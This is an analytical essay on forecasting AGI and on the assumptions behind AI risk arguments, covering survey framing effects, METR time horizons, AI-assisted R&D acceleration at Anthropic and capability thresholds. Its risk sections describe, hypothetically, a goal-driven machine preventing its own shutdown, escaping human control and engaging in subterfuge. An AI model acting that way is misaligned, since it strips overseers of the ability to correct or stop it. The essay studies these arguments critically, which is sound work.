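*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which would arrive when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", which would arrive when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were to judge feasibility regardless of adoption,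 and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

The combined forecast of the 1,714 researchers who answered the question about tasks gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047. The combined forecast of the 774 who answered the question about occupations gave the same chance of full automation by 2116. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do every task better than a person could do all of a surgeon's job, so full automation shouldn't take another 69 years.

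If both questions describe the same event, the entire gap is a framing effect, in which the way a question is asked changes the answer. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of an occupation that is hard to automate may have made a very late date seem natural. That would fit the smaller gap at the early end of the forecasts, where the dates for a 10 per cent chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

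The survey also measured how framing affected forecasts when the definition stayed the same. Some people gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task, while others gave the chance of it happening within a set number of years. The first method put even odds 17 years away and the second put them 34 years away. Framing could therefore also account for most of the 69-year gap, though the survey doesn't show how much each possible cause contributed.

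Earlier surveys show the same pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to do every task in 45 years, but expected full automation of every occupation to take 122 years. In a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another team used a lower bar, asking when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. The median answer was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 forecast for every task in the 2016 survey. The two surveys had different respondents, but lowering the bar seems to have made less difference than replacing "task" with "occupation".

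Some of the 2023 forecasts already look too conservative. The researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals within 22 years. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture less than three years later.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a new question to its regular panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median year was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

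| What has to happen | Who answered | 50% or median date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median worker | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 2060 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| AI is better than people at every cognitive task | Entrants in an online survey about AI in 2025 | 2030 |
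| Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | The panel's experts, 2026 | 2050 |

The date of 2030 comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Leaving out physical work must make the date earlier, and the choice of forecasters might too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that even surveys of researchers may overrepresent those who are optimistic about the field, and people who enter a forecasting contest about AI could be more optimistic still. The panel members were predicting when their colleagues would agree, which could be long after the machines were good enough, so their date of 2050 doesn't mean that experts have become more cautious since 2023.

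### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, has tried to avoid this problem by listing tests. Its weaker and stronger questions about the first "general AI system" each require a single system to pass four tests, so a company can't combine the results of a chatbot and a separate robot.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch it out |
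| Language or knowledge | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | 90% on average in a broad exam, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Reach the top quarter in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |
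| Estimate in spring 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |

The estimates come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold's betting market of the same name copies the second, stronger question and adds that at least some people must be able to pass every test.

Models have met parts of both lists. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, above the roughly 600 that the weaker question required. But it was trained on so much of the internet that its training data probably included more than ten SAT papers, and nobody outside OpenAI could check. Leading models passed the stronger question's 90 per cent average for knowledge in 2024. GPT-4.5 persuaded judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, but the test requires two hours with judges who are trying to expose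 it. Both questions were still open in spring 2026, so no system had yet shown that it could pass all the tests on either list.

The stronger question requires a system to assemble a model car, so it is partly a forecast about robots. A system could do original mathematics and run a company's accounts without counting as general, because it couldn't assemble the car. The weaker question's tests look old-fashioned, and few companies have any reason to test a new AI model on *Montezuma's Revenge* under the required conditions. The question could therefore stay open after models had become good enough to pass.

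Fixed tests make it possible to see when people change their minds. The median date for the stronger question was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The tests hadn't become easier, so forecasters in 2025 must have expected much faster progress than forecasters in 2022, who may have been different people.

### Did the Wright brothers need a definition?

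Sohl-Dickstein's comparison with the Wright brothers suggests that forecasters could manage without an agreed definition. Vastola, who heard him make it, adds that people could reasonably have quibbled about whether the first aeroplanes "really" flew, since they couldn't stay up as long as a bird or steer as neatly. But within about ten years of becoming reliable, aeroplanes were important in a world war, and nobody needed to settle that question first.

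The comparison works for tracking progress. The Wrights could do without a definition because they had measures such as distance and time in the air. AI researchers have similar measures, such as benchmarks and Epoch's index. Both sides of the argument over GPT-6 Astra could see that it was much better at learning new games than its predecessor.

It works less well for dating an event. The Wrights' first powered flight, in December 1903, lasted 12 seconds. The Smithsonian Institution nevertheless maintained for decades that Samuel Langley's Aerodrome, which had crashed into the Potomac River twice that autumn, was the first aeroplane capable of carrying a person. Orville Wright sent his machine to a museum in London in protest. The quarrel was partly about facts and partly about whether a machine could count as first because it might have flown.

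Vastola, who sees intelligence as a matter of degree, borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape that machines are slowly flooding. Arithmetic went under long ago, while the peaks are still dry. People can track this progress without defining intelligence, but to put a date on AGI they have to say which skills machines must match. The survey question about full automation was about when machines would match the last of them.

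People who say they don't need a definition may still rely on a threshold. Sohl-Dickstein (2026) gave his talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, in April at a workshop called "Post-AGI Science and Society".

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure that is closer to the Wrights' miles. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

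chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon, and k is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and k is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task, 80 per cent for a half-hour task and 20 per cent for an eight-hour task. METR also publishes a horizon for 80 per cent reliability, which would be half an hour in this example.

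The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model works by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

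Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Forecasts of a number like this are easy to score. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January prediction that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her prediction was much too low. November's 27 hours is close to what she predicted, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

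METR had to change its test tasks because too few remained that models failed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the previous set, in which only 31 of 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR hired unusually fast or slow workers, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be as short as 12 or as long as 62. The doubling time is much less uncertain, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

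Even so, doublings of the time horizon are not necessarily equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on the older tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart shows steady growth in human task time, but ability may not have grown as steadily.

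The larger limitation is that most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have answers a computer can check. The tasks also come with all the necessary instructions, so METR compares the model with a new employee rather than someone who has known the project for years. In November METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

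Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do at work. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside the companies. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability, 133 times the OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes.

A gap that size is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of when office workers will lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from Epoch's index, not a METR measurement, and 80 per cent success is a harsh standard for real work. If a quarter of a company's tasks are impossible because files are missing, no worker could reach 80 per cent on tasks of any length. METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude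 across kinds of valuable work.

### Milestones inside AI companies

No particular value of the time horizon marks a specific event. The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, wants to know when AI will take over the work of improving AI, so it forecasts specific milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

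In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. It arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of that year.

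Once the group had fixed the milestone, it could compare several ways of predicting it. Extrapolating from researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Extrapolating a graph of how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and the group's own model, adjusted to fit the latest evidence, gave February 2027. These estimates span about a year and a half, which is small next to 69 years, but they all come from one team and draw on overlapping evidence.

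Precise forecasts can also be clearly wrong. The group calculated from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of this happening by then, so the group had to ask what was wrong with its model. Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

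The milestones are harder to observe than they sound. No company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI, and one that did might keep the engineers for legal reasons or out of loyalty, so somebody would have to judge what the company *would* prefer. The milestones also cover only a small part of human ability. A Superhuman AI Researcher might be no use at nursing, and the group cares about it mainly because it could speed up the development of systems that can do such work.

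Forecasters still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, even with better measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch suggests that the two groups can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much AI systems with those scores will change the world.

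The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich has published every autumn since 2018, is at the other extreme. Benaich grades his own predictions a year later, and Lee reports that of last year's ten, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. The last of his nine predictions for the coming year, "AGI 2027", is the only one without a definition. On Agüera y Arcas's view, AGI arrived years ago, while on Metaculus's stronger question, the prediction will come true only if a machine can build the model car within about a year.

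## What AI risk arguments assume about intelligence

The best-known arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on the word "intelligence", whereas a forecaster can avoid it by naming a milestone, such as assembling a model car. In these arguments, machines are expected to become more intelligent than people, use that intelligence to improve themselves, and pursue goals that people cannot change. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between steps.

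### Can a very intelligent machine have any goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The only final goal of a machine far more intelligent than any person might be to make paperclips, or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

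Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. In that sense his orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, is plausible, because someone can know the fastest way to the station without knowing whether to catch a train. Bennett notes that Legg and Hutter's universal measure relies on the same separation, since it scores an agent only on the reward it collects. His own definition drops the separation because he treats a system's purpose as what it does, so a system with a different goal has a different task.

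Bostrom thought that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals, a claim he called instrumental convergence. This is why he worried that even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could be dangerous. It can't make paperclips after somebody switches it off, and it can make more of them if it controls more metal, energy and money.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

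1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. Premise 1 requires general intelligence, while premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the narrow skill that Bostrom described. A program that only chooses good moves in Go will never escape control, however well it plays. To escape, it would have to consider actions outside the game, such as bribing its opponent or disabling its off switch. But a system that can consider such actions could presumably also ask whether winning at Go is worth doing, and premise 2 does not allow the answer to matter.

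If the premises use different senses of "intelligence", the argument is invalid. If they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false, because a purely instrumental intelligence would not be enough to put a machine beyond human control, and a general intelligence might think about its goals and change them. They accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

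Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the standard argument is "very much alive and kicking". A defender can start by distinguishing the ability to plan in any domain from the ability to question one's own goals, since "general" might mean either. Escaping human control requires only the first. A machine can predict that somebody may switch it off, and plan a way to prevent it, without questioning its goals.

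An agent can think about its goal without giving it up. Suppose someone offers a mother a pill that would make her perfectly content but stop her caring about her children. She can understand the offer and still refuse, because she judges it by what she cares about now. Likewise, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could consider a nobler goal, predict that adopting it would lead to fewer paperclips, and reject it.

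Reflection would make such a machine safe only if there were moral truths that changed the goals of anyone clever enough to discover them. Some philosophers believe there are, but this is a much stronger claim than saying that moral truths exist, since a person can know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

The charge of equivocation fails because a defender can use Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence in both premises, as long as the prediction and planning cover enough of the world. But the argument still has a gap, because Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while the risk depends on which are likely. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for behaving well, with imperfect results, so the goals that models end up with are not a random sample of the possible ones. Finding out how often this process produces a dangerous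 goal requires studying the training, whichever definition of intelligence is used.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and people would soon be far behind.

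The first step of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task must be better at designing machines. But we can't use the definition to infer that a real system is better at designing machines, because real systems are better at some tasks than others. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster without being able to write a chess program.

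In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers restated the intelligence explosion argument so that it doesn't depend on a general measure of intelligence. His version requires a capacity that improves itself, so that a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems with still more. That capacity must also correlate with others we care about. It could be skill at AI research, and the others might include medicine, persuasion and military planning.

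The word "proportionately" is important. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as capable as the first. If the gains halve each time instead, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

Critics have mostly argued that the gains would shrink. Chollet did so in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), two years before he published his definition. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a superhuman brain without them would achieve little. In his view, people today accomplish more than people did 10,000 years ago mainly because of books, tools and institutions. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, yet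 progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists has soared.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He cites research by economists showing that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because even when most of a process speeds up, its slowest part still limits the whole.

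Vastola objects that some problems are hard for any reasoner. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product takes a very long time with any known method on an ordinary computer. He thinks science is more like recovering the primes. Aristotle and Newton were intelligent, but they had too many plausible theories to search through and too little data to choose between them. Copernicus's theory at first fitted the observations no better than Ptolemy's. Vastola therefore doubts that a superintelligent AI, especially one that started with the knowledge of a thousand years ago, could solve quantum gravity quickly. He is less sure how hard taking over the world would be, though "that seems pretty hard too".

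These objections concern how fast the returns to research diminish, a question that observation can help settle. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) frames the argument in terms of these returns, without mentioning an intelligence explosion. Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

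METR looked for signs of this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

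| Estimate | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure is hard to interpret. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up. But Anthropic's models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

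Faster progress is evidence for Good's argument only if AI is causing it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and traced it to the arrival of reasoning models, which people could have invented without much help from AI.

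Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which, in a normal year, the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined improvement of 9 times. Two such years in one would be an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

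Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. She assumes that their labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, which a company could not get by hiring ten times as many people.

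Bottlenecks could make the true figure much lower. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and AI speeds up only the coding. If the other work is a strict bottleneck, the kind METR researcher Kwa considers, even instant coding can at most double their output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Either AI has also sped up the other work, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

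The evidence so far favours the feedback loop that Good described. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, and Cotra's calculation allows for it, but AI seems to have more than made up for it at Anthropic over the past year. This is compatible with Chollet's point about context, because Anthropic's models work in a company with engineers, experiments and huge numbers of chips, rather than improving themselves in isolation.

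One year of faster progress is not enough to establish whether an intelligence explosion will follow, because it fits both gains that keep growing and gains that are about to shrink, just as both series in the example begin with 10 per cent. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well. Anthropic wrote in June that no AI could yet design its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point was not inevitable.

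METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas in Vastola's hard problems a good answer is difficult to find and experiments often can't tell rival answers apart. For the same reason, Chalmers's second condition is still uncertain. Skill at AI research could grow quickly without an equal gain in running a hospital or winning a war, particularly if models' abilities rise together only because developers work on all of them.

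### Do cleverer systems pursue their goals more consistently?

Some arguments about AI risk assume that an intelligent machine will pursue its goal consistently. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, has one goal and sticks to it. A machine able to escape control would be less of a threat if it kept losing track of its goal. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, something like this consistency follows from the definition, because an agent that pursues its rewards erratically collects fewer of them. If intelligence means doing well on tests or making discoveries, the definition doesn't settle whether an intelligent machine would pursue its goals consistently.

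For his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of researchers to rank machines, animals, people and institutions. Some ranked them by intelligence, and others by coherence, meaning how far their behaviour served a single set of goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. For instance, an ant is single-minded, while a clever person may have conflicting goals, such as finishing a novel and watching television all evening.

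The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It recorded people's impressions, and people understand their own conflicting wishes much better than an ant's. A simple creature may also look coherent because it can do so little.

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the impressions with measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave a model the same task many times and divided its errors into bias and variance. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has a bias. One that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, but right on average, has only variance. In its simplest form, their measure is:

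incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is near 0 for a model that makes the same mistake each time, as a model pursuing the wrong goal should, and near 1 for a model that fails erratically. The researchers tested reasoning models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, and trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser.

On every task the researchers tried, models failed more incoherently the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were usually more coherent on easy questions, but on hard ones they were often no better and sometimes worse. Among the small networks, bigger ones learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

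That conclusion needs care, because incoherence is a share of the error and not an amount. In this invented example, the stronger model is three times as incoherent as the weaker one:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

Yet the stronger model is also less erratic, since its variance has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06. Its incoherence has risen only because its bias has fallen even faster. Users would find it much more dependable.

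The study tested models from 2025. Models can now complete much longer tasks, and a model can't finish a task that takes a person several days unless it keeps working toward the same goal over many steps. This suggests newer models are more consistent in absolute terms, whatever share of their remaining errors is random. The study is still evidence against assuming that a model's failures reveal a hidden goal. It is weaker evidence about what a model with a bad goal would do, because most of its tasks had a right answer that the model was trying to give.

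### Thresholds instead of intelligence

AI companies have largely stopped relying on the word "intelligence" when they decide which precautions to take. Anthropic's policy lists capabilities, each with its own precautions. One is the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Testers can investigate this ability without deciding whether the system is intelligent or good at anything else.

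Another entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge and for pursuing goals independently. That threshold is far below superintelligence, and a system could cross it without improving if a company gave it more access. Anthropic says it will report both what its systems can do and what they tend to do, which separates ability from motive much as Bostrom did.

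The entry closest to the intelligence explosion is about automating research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and not because of more staff or computing power.

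The doubling is relative to the fastest progress that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further. This definition is close to Chalmers's self-improving capacity, but it specifies a number. Anthropic clarified it in April after readers found the original wording unclear.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't check the forecasts, and Anthropic has not said how much acceleration it expects or when.

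Naming the capability allowed outsiders to assess Anthropic's July models more exactly than they could have by asking whether the models were superintelligent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the private version of the company's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2.

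A precise threshold can still trigger action too late, because faster progress appears in test scores only after the research has happened. In November, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Anthropic's decision to let itself act on expectations is sensible, though it gives up some precision. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

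Anthropic has not entirely avoided the need for a general measure, either. The threshold refers to the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", so somebody has to combine many abilities into one number and decide what counts as twice as much progress. A point on the Epoch index, on which Anthropic modelled its own, depends on the curve Epoch chose. With a different but equally reasonable scale, 1.97 might have been 1.6 or 2.4.

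A list of dangers also covers only those that somebody thought of. Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons development in its research threshold, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because AI research is easier to assess. A model that became unusually good at manipulating officials, for example, might cross none of these thresholds.
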